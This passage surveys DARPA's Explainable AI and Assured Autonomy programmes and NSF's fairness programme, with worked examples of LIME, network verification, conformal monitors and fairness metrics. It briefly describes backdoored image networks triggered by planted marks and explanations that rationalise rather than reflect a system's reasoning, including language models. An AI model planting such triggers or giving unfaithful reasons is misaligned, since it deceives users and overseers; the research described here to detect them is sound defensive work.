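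*Model induction* treats the original system as a black box, experiments on it, and builds a simpler approximate model from the results. DARPA's example was a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published that year, which they called LIME. It doesn't try to imitate the whole system. It looks for a simple model g that behaves like the complicated model f close to one case, x, by solving

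ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ],

where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

Each z is an altered version of x, and π_x(z) is a weight that is larger for versions closer to x. L is the sum of the weighted squared differences between the two models' outputs. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which would stop the explanation of a large picture from using hundreds of parts.

Suppose an analyst's software gives an 84% probability that a photograph shows a truck being loaded. LIME hides the truck, the crane beside it, or both, and runs the software again.

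| Visible parts | Software's score, f | Weight, π | Simple model, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and crane | 0.84 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Truck only | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Crane only | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The best-fitting sum is g = 0.02 + 0.60 × (truck visible) + 0.20 × (crane visible), so LIME's explanation is that the truck counted three times as much as the crane. The fit is closest for the original photograph and worst for the version with both parts hidden, because LIME gave that version the least weight. Different weights would have given somewhat different numbers. Hiding parts also produces pictures unlike anything in the software's training data, a form of distribution shift, so its answers to them may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs.

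Charles River Analytics looked for where a network represented concepts that people use, then included or removed a concept and recorded how the output changed. It used the results to build a causal model, which it turned into a story for the user.

The Rutgers team explained a system with examples chosen by a method called Bayesian teaching. The method models a learner who has several ideas about how the system works and revises them after each example. It then picks the examples that would bring this learner closest to the system's actual conclusions. For instance, if the learner suspects that a program recognises angry faces by either the brow or the mouth, a face with a lowered brow and a relaxed mouth that the program still calls angry would rule out the mouth, while an angry face showing both signs would not help the learner decide.

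### How DARPA tested explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory, which was not one of the developers, evaluated the teams' work. David Aha, who wrote the 2019 account with Gunning, led the evaluation. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team and helped design the tests. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists the psychology team's members as himself, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller.

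According to Gunning and Aha, only experiments with people can establish whether an explanation works, although automatic scoring would be more convenient. However, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an estimate that only about 20% of projects evaluating explainable AI involved human subjects.

The evaluation had four conditions. In the first, people used the explainable system without explanations. In the second, the system explained every recommendation, decision or action. In the third, it gave only partial explanations, so that researchers could measure what each feature added. In the fourth, people used one of the best existing non-explainable systems.

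The fourth condition is needed because explanations can improve analysts' decisions without making the explainable system more useful than an ordinary one. Suppose that analysts using the explainable system reach the right decision 65% of the time without explanations, 72% with full explanations, and 71% when the explanations leave out the heatmap, but 75% with the ordinary system. The explanations add seven percentage points, about one of which comes from the heatmap. But the analysts would still do better with the ordinary system, which explains nothing but makes fewer mistakes.

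The measures came from the psychology team's model of how an explanation affects the user. An explanation may satisfy the user, which the researchers could measure with ratings. It may improve the user's mental model, or understanding of how the system works, which the researchers could test by asking the user to predict what the system would do in a new situation. A better mental model may help the user perform the task, and should also lead to appropriate trust, meaning that the user knows when to rely on the system and when not to.

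Appropriate trust is different from more trust. If a system gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right, an analyst who accepts them all makes 80 correct decisions. An analyst who rejects 15 of the bad ones and 5 of the good ones makes 90 correct decisions, 75 by accepting good recommendations and 15 by rejecting bad ones. A programme that measured only how often people followed the system would rate the first analyst higher.

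DARPA planned an 18-month phase in which teams tested their systems on problems they had chosen themselves, followed by a 30-month phase of government evaluations. The first formal evaluations took place in the autumn of 2018. Results from the first phase could show whether a team's explanations helped its users, but could not be used to rank the methods, because the teams had worked on different problems. For example, a drone operator's performance in a flight simulator cannot be measured on the same scale as a volunteer's answers about a photograph.

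### What the programme found

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 briefing by Matt Turek of DARPA, reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in user studies. This was the agency's own assessment. Researchers guided about 1,900 participants in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 completed the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Turek drew on the evaluators' May 2019 report on the first phase, so the figure may leave out some later work.

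Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that only gave decisions. Explanations did not improve performance as readily. The task had to be difficult, since people who can already see the right answer gain little from an explanation. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But interpreting them took mental effort, which could make people perform worse. The measurements could also change over time, so a single session might give the wrong impression of how someone would work with a system over months.

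These conditions fit the analyst and the operator fairly well, since both do difficult work and need to catch a system's mistakes. However, about 85% of the participants were unsupervised, and probably few were analysts or drone operators. The findings are good evidence of how people in general respond to explanations, but weaker evidence that explanations would improve intelligence agencies' decisions.

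Turek also described work by Rutgers and GE Healthcare on a program that detects collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, in chest X-rays. The program explained each decision by showing examples of the X-rays it had learned from. In a user study, radiologists were better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had therefore formed a good mental model of the program, including some of its mistakes, which should help them know when to overrule it. The result doesn't establish that they made better diagnoses.

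Berkeley's "guided zoom" used explanations to improve a network's accuracy. After the network makes a first guess, the method compares the part of the picture that led to that guess with the evidence the network used for the same answer during training, and it can change the answer if the two do not match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains are modest, but they are evidence that explainability does not always reduce accuracy.

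Carnegie Mellon used its tools to detect sabotaged networks. An attacker who can tamper with a network's training can plant a backdoor, so that the network works normally until a particular mark appears in a picture. In joint work with IARPA, the team built a tool that lets a person look for possible marks and test them. As of September 2020, people using the tool were better at finding sabotaged networks than the existing automatic systems were alone. The team also found that a backdoor can be triggered without the exact mark, so people other than the original saboteur could exploit it.

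Another Berkeley result came close to Gunning's "extra credit". The team built driving software that gives reasons and accepts written advice from its user. Turek reported that the advice made the software safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. This suggests that explanations have limited value to people who cannot act on them. At the end of the programme, DARPA planned to release a library of the teams' software, which DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes as material for further refinement and for defence or commercial use.

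### Whether explanations help the people who use them

Critics doubt that many explanations describe what the system actually did. DARPA's call for proposals left room for this problem by inviting model induction techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. A plausible explanation can satisfy a user and still be false, as when a network identifies a woodpecker from the bark in the image but its explanation cites the bird's red spot.

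Heatmaps raise the same doubt, and researchers can test them directly. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the learned values with random numbers. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before. Those methods mostly picked out the edges of objects, which look convincing whether or not the network used them. Grad-CAM, which Raytheon BBN used, passed. The test therefore counts against particular methods, not heatmaps in general, and a method that passes could still mislead in other ways.

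Supporters of explainable AI can also point to the programme's test of mental models. An explanation unrelated to how a system behaves should not help anyone predict its next answer, so the radiologists' success at prediction is some evidence that the explanations they were given reflected the program's behaviour. But people mostly practise on typical cases, and an explanation that works well on a thousand ordinary X-rays could still mislead on an unusual one, where an operator most needs it.

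Over-trust is a more practical worry. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment on matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. The researchers designed it with Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon, an expert on peer review, and used stand-in participants and a simplified task. Most participants who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped. The explanations made people more confident, but their decisions were statistically worse. DARPA's programme measured satisfaction and performance separately, which matters because satisfaction rose in this experiment while performance fell.

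Other experiments have found the opposite. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports three studies by computer scientists and psychologists, one held at a science and art festival, in which people identified mushrooms with the help of AI. Visual explanations led people to trust the system more appropriately and make more correct decisions. Some of these results came from preprints that had not yet been published in a journal.

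The two findings are compatible if explanations help mainly when the user can check them. Someone holding a mushroom can compare a highlighted patch of the photograph with the real cap and gills, but highlighted phrases in a paper offer no such check, since a reviewer may share the paper's vocabulary without knowing its subject. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and explanation methods. It does fit DARPA's finding that explanations are more useful when the AI is wrong, provided the user knows enough to notice. If it is right, an experienced analyst might benefit from the same explanation that makes a novice overconfident, and results from anonymous online participants may not apply to either.

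Researchers had still not settled the question in 2025. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found many contradictions in research on explanations for data analysis, the kind of work DARPA's analyst does. It attributed them mainly to studies that describe the task poorly, take it out of context, or do too little testing with intended users. It recommended that researchers report how much their participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis, to help others test whether expertise explains the conflicting results.

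By 2026 many people were using language models that can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. As with networks trained to describe their decisions in words, the reason may be one that a person would find convincing and not the one that produced the answer. DARPA's researchers had to work hard to get a system to give any reasons, while users of these newer systems have more difficulty telling which reasons to believe.

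## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, from 2017

In August 2017, three months after the Explainable AI research began, DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to develop evidence of safety for vehicles that depend on machine learning. An explanation can help an operator decide when to trust a drone, but it doesn't establish that the drone is safe enough to fly. *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2017) lists unmanned aircraft that share controlled airspace with passenger planes as one intended use. The Future of Life Institute had included verification in its 2015 call, but DARPA wanted tools that worked on military vehicles and planned to get them in four years.

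### Why existing certification did not fit

To get aircraft software approved, engineers have to show that it does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Under the main civil standard, DO-178C, they write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. They have to account for any code the tests miss, because it might do something the requirements don't call for. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) described the aim as showing "that there are no surprises". Darren Cofer worked for Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment company that led one of the programme's teams.

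This check reveals very little about a neural network. A few pictures can exercise all of TaxiNet's code, because the network does much the same arithmetic on every picture. No single number inside the network corresponds to a requirement. Cofer (2023) pointed out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the tests can cover 100% of a network and still miss both unintended behaviour and gaps in its training data.

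Certification also depends on the assumption that a system stops changing once it enters service. A system that keeps learning might behave differently a month after its approval. Even a fixed network can meet conditions missing from its training data, so the evidence for its safety can go out of date without any change to the software. In its briefing for applicants, DARPA compared two kinds of electronic brakes. Engineers could assure the safety of brakes that a driver operates, but not of brakes that apply themselves to avoid a collision, if a trained network recognises the obstacle and a second learning system works out how the car responds.

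Some developers of self-driving cars proposed to avoid the problem by comparing accident rates, arguing that an automated car is safe enough if it has no more accidents per mile than a human driver. But serious accidents are so rare that the comparison would require 11 billion miles of driving, according to a RAND Corporation estimate that DARPA cited. That would take 500 years and cost $6 billion. Simulation can reduce the number of physical trials, but DARPA thought it offered very little confidence about rare disasters. Testing every input is also impossible. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculated that a colour camera with only 256 × 256 pixels can produce 16,777,216^65,536 different pictures.

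### What DARPA asked for

The programme's approach was *continual assurance*, which DARPA defined as assurance of a system's safety and correct functioning that engineers provide provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate in use as the system and its environment change. *Learning-enabled components* need this assurance because their behaviour comes from knowledge acquired through a learning process. TaxiNet's network is a learning-enabled component, but the handwritten controller that steers the aircraft is not.

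Much of the programme relied on what DARPA called conditional evidence, which is valid only while certain conditions hold. For example, a proof might establish that an aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as the network's estimate of the aircraft's position is accurate to within a metre. Engineers need an onboard monitor to detect when this condition may have failed, and a way to withdraw the conclusion in that case.

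DARPA divided the work into design and verification tools, monitoring of systems in use, "dynamic" assurance cases that change with the evidence, and vehicles to test them on. Organisations that supplied vehicles could not also win awards for the methods, so no organisation set the tests for its own methods. DARPA gave applicants example targets for the progress it wanted and asked them to propose their own matching measures.

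| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities describing the system, such as speed and heading | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components verified | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing for monitors | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One-tenth | One-hundredth | One-thousandth |

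The plan allowed 18 months for the first phase, starting in May 2018, and 15 months for each of the others. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) names the main teams. In the air, Boeing provided an aircraft and simulator for the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the engineering contractor SGT. On land, HRL Laboratories worked with an Army research centre on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. At sea, Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an autonomous undersea vehicle.

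Collins had partners at Stanford, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which publishes the programme's software. SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* lists $2.02 million for SRI's part alone, more than twelve times the average project grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round.

### Proving what a network will do

Most neural networks consist of layers of simple units called neurons. A common kind of neuron calculates ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 if it is not. Suppose that a tiny network takes one input, x, between 0 and 2, and returns

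y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Trying a thousand values of x would not prove it, because a violation could lie between two of them.

A fast method called interval bounds tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The method therefore gives y a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. In fact y cannot reach 2, because ReLU(x) would have to be 2, which requires x = 2, and ReLU(x − 1) would have to be 0, which requires x to be 1 or less.

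Splitting the problem into cases removes this contradiction:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron returns 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, both neurons return positive values or zero, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range of y is 0 to 1, and the claim holds. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 of them, a number with 91 digits.

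Newer tools first look for better bounds. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the value of ReLU(x − 1) is never above the line x/2 and never below the line x − 1. Substituting these lines into the formula gives y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0, and y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. The lines give the exact answer without any splitting because they record how both neurons depend on x. In a larger network the lines fit less well, so the tool splits a few of the neurons that loosen the bounds most and recalculates the lines for each case.

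Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools still work this way, using graphics processors for speed. ACAS Xu, a standard test in 2017, gives a measure of progress since the programme began. It is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and only five inputs. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

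In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, Vanderbilt University's team set itself the much harder goal of verifying networks like VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, in less than an hour. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The 2026 competition included 18 questions about VGG-16, with an average of 20 minutes for each. The organisers include problems to challenge the tools, so this does not mean that any tool solved them. The questions varied greatly in difficulty, since some allowed a single pixel to change and others allowed all 150,528 input values to change at once.

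In the competition's main track, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, about 94%. It proved the required property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Researchers proposed the questions and the contestants voted on which to count, so an engineer should not expect the same success rate on a new system. In a separate experiment on a network that classifies very small photographs, the tool had 1,000 seconds per question and ran out of time on 14% of them. The competition's runner-up settled 3,108 questions. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

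### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A proof covers only the inputs that the engineer described, so a vehicle also needs to detect any other input. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes how Vanderbilt's team did this with conformal anomaly detection, which is closely related to the method in Thomas Dietterich's 2015 project for the Future of Life Institute.

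The engineers train an additional network to compress each picture into a few numbers and then rebuild it. This network rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error is a measure of strangeness. They then record the strangeness scores of some familiar pictures that they kept out of the training, called the calibration set. When a new picture arrives, the monitor calculates how many calibration scores are at least as extreme as the new one. If 2 of 99 are, then

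p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03.

The 1 added to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the new picture itself. The result means only about 3% of familiar pictures would look this strange.

A low p-value is not enough to justify an alarm. If a camera took 20 pictures a second, and they were independent of one another, a value of 0.03 or less would appear about every 1.7 seconds with nothing wrong. The monitor therefore rebuilds each picture several times with small random variations, and combines the resulting p-values, p₁ to p_N, into one number:

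M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε.

This resembles the winnings from a series of bets that the picture is unfamiliar. At ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the stake by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.03 multiplies it by about 2.9, so five of them turn a stake of 1 into about 200. A p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625, so five of them leave about 0.1. If the picture is familiar, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected profit is zero. The integral averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so the engineers don't have to choose one.

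Finally, the monitor keeps a running total. After each picture it adds M and subtracts a fixed allowance, never letting the total fall below zero, and it raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 10, one picture with M = 8 raises the total from zero to 6, which falls back to zero if the next pictures are ordinary. If the next picture also has M = 8, the total reaches 12 and sets off the alarm.

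The team tested a version of the monitor on airport images from Boeing, using 23,403 pictures of aeroplanes and ground vehicles for training and 5,841 for calibration. This version measured a picture's strangeness by its distance from the centre of the familiar ones. It then had to pick out 1,135 pictures of people, an unfamiliar kind, from 3,249 pictures of familiar kinds. It scored about 0.85 on a standard measure, meaning that it would rate a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one about 85% of the time. That is much better than chance, but not reliable enough on its own to decide whether an aircraft should stop.

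The network may also steer correctly from an unfamiliar picture, such as one with a new hangar in the background. Vanderbilt partly addressed this by weighting the rebuilding error by a heatmap of the parts of the picture that affect the network's output, so that the hangar would count for less. Missed errors are harder to prevent, because a picture that looks ordinary triggers no alarm even if the network misreads it.

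### Joining the evidence into an argument

A proof, a set of simulator tests and a monitor each cover part of a system's safety. An *assurance case* joins them into a structured argument, in which each claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims. A simple one for a taxiing aircraft might claim that the aircraft stays on the taxiway because of three smaller claims:

- The controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whenever the position estimate is within a metre of the truth. The evidence is a mathematical proof.
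- The network's estimates are that accurate on pictures like its training data. The evidence is a large number of simulator runs.
- The monitor detects other pictures soon enough for the aircraft to stop. The evidence is a test of the monitor and of the brakes.

Writing out the argument lets a regulator see which claim fails if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong. The regulator inspects an ordinary assurance case before the system enters service, but in a dynamic one, some evidence continues to arrive during operation, and the system uses it to reassess the argument.

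In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) proposed expressing assurance as the probability that the whole system has a required property. They worked for KBR, the company that had bought SGT, and applied the idea to an autonomous aviation system. As a much simplified example, suppose an aircraft stays within its limits with probability 0.999 when the camera's pictures are familiar and 0.90 when they are not. If the monitor puts the chance that the pictures are familiar at 95%, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.994. If fog lowers that chance to 50%, the overall probability falls to about 0.95. An aircraft instructed to slow down whenever the overall probability is below 0.99 would then do so before making any visible mistake.

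### What the demonstrations found

The taxiing work produced the most detailed results. When Berkeley's researchers tested TaxiNet, Boeing did not tell them which pictures it had used for training, so that they could not aim at known gaps. Fremont and colleagues found the early-morning failures by using their software to search over the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Retraining cut the share of simulated runs that left the runway to 0.6% in one version, which is still far too high for real use.

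Collins assumed that the network would sometimes fail and tried to make failure harmless. In Cofer's design, the network steers while separate monitors estimate the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, ordinary image processing and acceleration measurements. A selector picks the estimate with the least uncertainty, and another program decides whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or halt. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which matters because an aircraft stopped on a runway is itself a hazard.

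To test this design, the team used networks it had deliberately trained badly. One had seen only morning pictures and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another had seen only afternoon pictures and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These tests are good evidence that the monitors work when a network fails in a way the engineers expected, but weaker evidence that they work when it fails in a way nobody planned.

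DARPA reported that the methods also worked on a small test aircraft, where they detected an obstacle, steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when someone obscured the camera's view. HRL's vehicle used a verified method to sort laser measurements into ground and obstacles. The undersea vehicle inspected a structure on the seabed without a map. DARPA said the undersea vehicle used "significantly" less time and energy, but gave no figures for either vehicle. Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager, said the technologies needed more work before real-world use.

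Later work on avoiding mid-air collisions illustrated what verification can add to testing. Cong Liu, Cofer and Denis Osipychev of Boeing used the verification tool Marabou to check a network that Boeing had trained to steer around another aircraft. Cofer reported that the analysis showed the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance. In the demonstration, a monitor compared the network's planned route with one from a simpler backup planner and could switch to the backup.

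### Limits, and the teams' answers

Someone has to write the property before a tool can prove it. In collision avoidance, the network received a few numbers such as distance and direction, so an engineer could define a safe turn in those terms. This is much harder when the input is a camera image. An engineer can prove that changing every pixel slightly will not change TaxiNet's estimate by more than, say, 20 centimetres. But if the original estimate was 3 metres wrong, the proof shows only that it stays about 3 metres wrong.

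One way around this is to have a second network generate the images. Ladner and colleagues describe an aircraft taxiing problem in which a generator produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. When the generator is joined to the controller, the verification tool has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and engineers can write requirements directly about positions. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce, which may not include every image a real camera would take.

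*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses TaxiNet's controller and aircraft without the 24-layer network, and works out which estimates the network would have to produce for the aircraft to stay safe. This gives engineers a precise requirement for the network, but they still have to check whether the network meets it.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, one of the leading verifiers gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner gave only one. Most proofs also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so a guarantee can fail in cases very close to the limit.

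Cofer himself pointed out that monitors help only if they are simpler to verify than the network they check. Satellite navigation meets that condition well on a taxiway, but an aircraft that can rely on it may not need a network at all. The network is probably there because military vehicles may have to operate where satellite signals are jammed. The aircraft would then depend on its other monitors, and ordinary image processing may struggle in the same fog as the network.

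Ellis and colleagues, two of them at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth and one at the Army Research Laboratory, made a more practical criticism. They credited the programme with advances in formal methods and monitoring, but argued that the remaining gaps would stay unclear until researchers worked out how such methods fit into systems engineering, the process by which the military specifies, builds, buys and maintains equipment. They matched recent research to the stages of that process and found that most of it concerned development, which left less for the officials who decide whether to accept a vehicle and the crews who keep it safe for years. They thought research like that in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could make vehicles safer, but noted that it mostly dealt with agents in artificial environments, not physical robots.

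The teams had partly addressed this criticism. Vanderbilt had combined its methods in one set of tools covering design, training, verification and assurance cases. Collins worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on how formal methods could count towards certification, and industry committees were drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft.

Cofer proposed starting with networks whose failure would have only minor effects. Engineers could treat these as black boxes and test whether they met their requirements, without having to rule out unintended behaviour. He thought that proofs and very dense testing could support even the most critical uses of small networks with a few numerical inputs. He did not expect large vision networks to meet those standards yet, although the aircraft industry had the fewest alternatives to them. The plan is realistic for aviation, but TaxiNet,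 the programme's best-known example, is among the systems that would have to wait.

### What DARPA did next

DARPA's next programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), tried to change the systems as well as the methods for checking them. In its 2022 call, DARPA asked for AI that combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules. For example, a network might recognise another aircraft and estimate its distance, while written rules determine which aircraft gives way. Engineers could then verify the rules by familiar methods and concentrate their new tools on the recognition. Collins joined ANSR with a project that kept the run-time monitors and dynamic assurance cases from Assured Autonomy.

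DARPA has since sought proposals for another programme, CLARA, which also combines machine learning with automated reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* attributes this approach to the difficulty of explaining and verifying machine learning on its own.

By 2026 engineers were also putting large language models and related systems into robots and vehicles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that nobody can completely specify or analyse such a model's behaviour. It proposes placing explicit boundaries around the model and building the trusted parts of the system outside it, much as Collins had done with the taxiing aircraft.

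## The NSF and Amazon fairness programme, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 NSF began Fairness in Artificial Intelligence (FAI), a programme for people affected by a machine's decisions, such as job applicants, patients and defendants awaiting trial. DARPA had designed Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy for people who operate machines. NSF shared the cost of FAI with Amazon, which sells AI products. Each partner contributed about $10 million over three years, according to Henry Kautz, director of the NSF division that ran the programme, in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*.

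This was slightly more than Open Philanthropy spent on its 2021 call, but a small amount for NSF. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, a commentary published while the third call was open, put NSF's share at around $3.3 million a year. Congress had approved $868 million for NSF's AI spending in 2021, though much of that paid for applying AI in other fields. Brookings roughly estimated that fundamental AI research received $100 million to $150 million, of which FAI would be 2% or 3%.

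The programme had precedents outside computing. The federal government began to shape bioethics research in the 1970s, after press reports on the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left Black men untreated. From 1990 it funded research on the ethical and social implications of genetics, alongside the Human Genome Project. In 2018 NSF started a set of 21 exploratory grants on AI's effects on society, which Brookings regards as FAI's forerunner.

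### The three calls

*NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (NSF 19-571, 2019) set out the rules of the first round, which had a deadline of 25 June 2019. It invited computational research on fairness, in which it included transparency, explainability, accountability and the detection of bias. Its examples included algorithms that adjust quickly to differences between population subgroups, statistical methods for detecting bias in a system already in use, and proofs that some definitions of fairness are inconsistent with one another.

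Other funders were paying for similar techniques under different names. An algorithm that adjusts to an unfamiliar subgroup is handling distribution shift. A statistical check on a running system is similar to the monitor Vanderbilt built for DARPA, except that it detects unequal treatment instead of unfamiliar images.

Applicants could request $750,000 to $1.25 million for up to three years, and NSF expected to make six to nine awards from a budget of $7.6 million. It set no special limit on overhead, but even with overhead at 50% of direct costs, the smallest award would leave $500,000 for research, more than three times the average project grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. NSF prohibited voluntary cost sharing, so rich universities could not improve their chances by offering some of their own money. Only American universities and non-profit organisations could apply,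 whereas the Institute had accepted independent researchers from any country.

NSF added three criteria to its normal review process. Reviewers had to judge how well a proposal advanced computer science relevant to fairness, how it would put the results into real systems, and how it would measure success. Each proposal needed a separate section on each criterion, and NSF would return without review any proposal that left one out.

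The second call, NSF 20-566, had a deadline of 13 July 2020. The Computing Community Consortium's CCC Blog quoted what appears to be the call's list of topics, which had grown to include "fairness objectives" and "broad accessibility and utility". The third call, *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (NSF 21-585, 2021), added inclusivity, social biases and participatory design, in which people who will be affected by a system help to design it.

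By 2021 NSF was also more explicit about the limits of mathematics. It said fairness might be a "socio-technical challenge" and noted that computer scientists had mostly focused on statistical measures, many borrowed from educational testing and studies of fair employment. Different measures can lead to different conclusions, and NSF argued that choosing between them requires the views of policymakers, business leaders and the justice system, among others. Yet in 2021 it also required the lead researcher to have expertise in computing, which in 2019 it had only "expected".

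The 2021 call cited the 2019 national research plan, particularly Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal implications. NSF did not cite Strategy 4, on safety and security, although the White House had argued in 2016 that safety and fairness present engineers with similar problems. The deadline was 3 August. NSF reduced the award range to $600,000 to $1 million per project and planned 10 to 12 awards from the same $7.6 million. It listed this as the only significant change since the second call, so some of the other new wording may date from 2020.

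### Why software can be fair by one test and unfair by another

Suppose that a court uses software to mark defendants as high risk if it predicts that the police will arrest them again before trial. The court handles 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. If it released everyone, the police would rearrest 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' *base rates*. Three common criteria of fairness are:

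- *Demographic parity*, which NSF called statistical parity: the software marks the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates*: the two groups have the same miss rate, which is the share of people the police would rearrest whom the software fails to mark. They also have the same false positive rate, which is the share of people the police would not rearrest whom the software marks anyway.
- *Predictive parity*: a mark is equally likely to be correct in either group. This likelihood is the software's precision.

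Suppose that the software has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the police would rearrest | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, marked | 400 | 160 |
| Of these, missed | 100 | 40 |
| People the police would not rearrest | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly marked | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

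The software satisfies predictive parity and has equal miss rates, but a harmless member of group A is four times as likely to receive a mark as a harmless member of group B. A better algorithm with the same precision and miss rate could not avoid this, because the definitions themselves fix the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate),

where p is the base rate. The last two factors are 0.2/0.8 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.2 for both groups. The first factor is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for group B, which gives false positive rates of 20% and 5%. Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a related result the same year.

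An engineer can choose which criterion to give up. If the software cut group A's false positive rate to 5% and still caught 400 of the 500, it would wrongly mark only 25 people. The two groups' error rates would then be equal, but 94% of marks would be correct in group A (400 of 425) and 80% in group B. A judge who treated all marks alike would be too harsh on the marked members of group B.

Demographic parity would require the software to mark, for example, 350 people in each group. It would then miss at least 150 of the 500 in group A, and at least 150 of its 350 marks in group B would be wrong.

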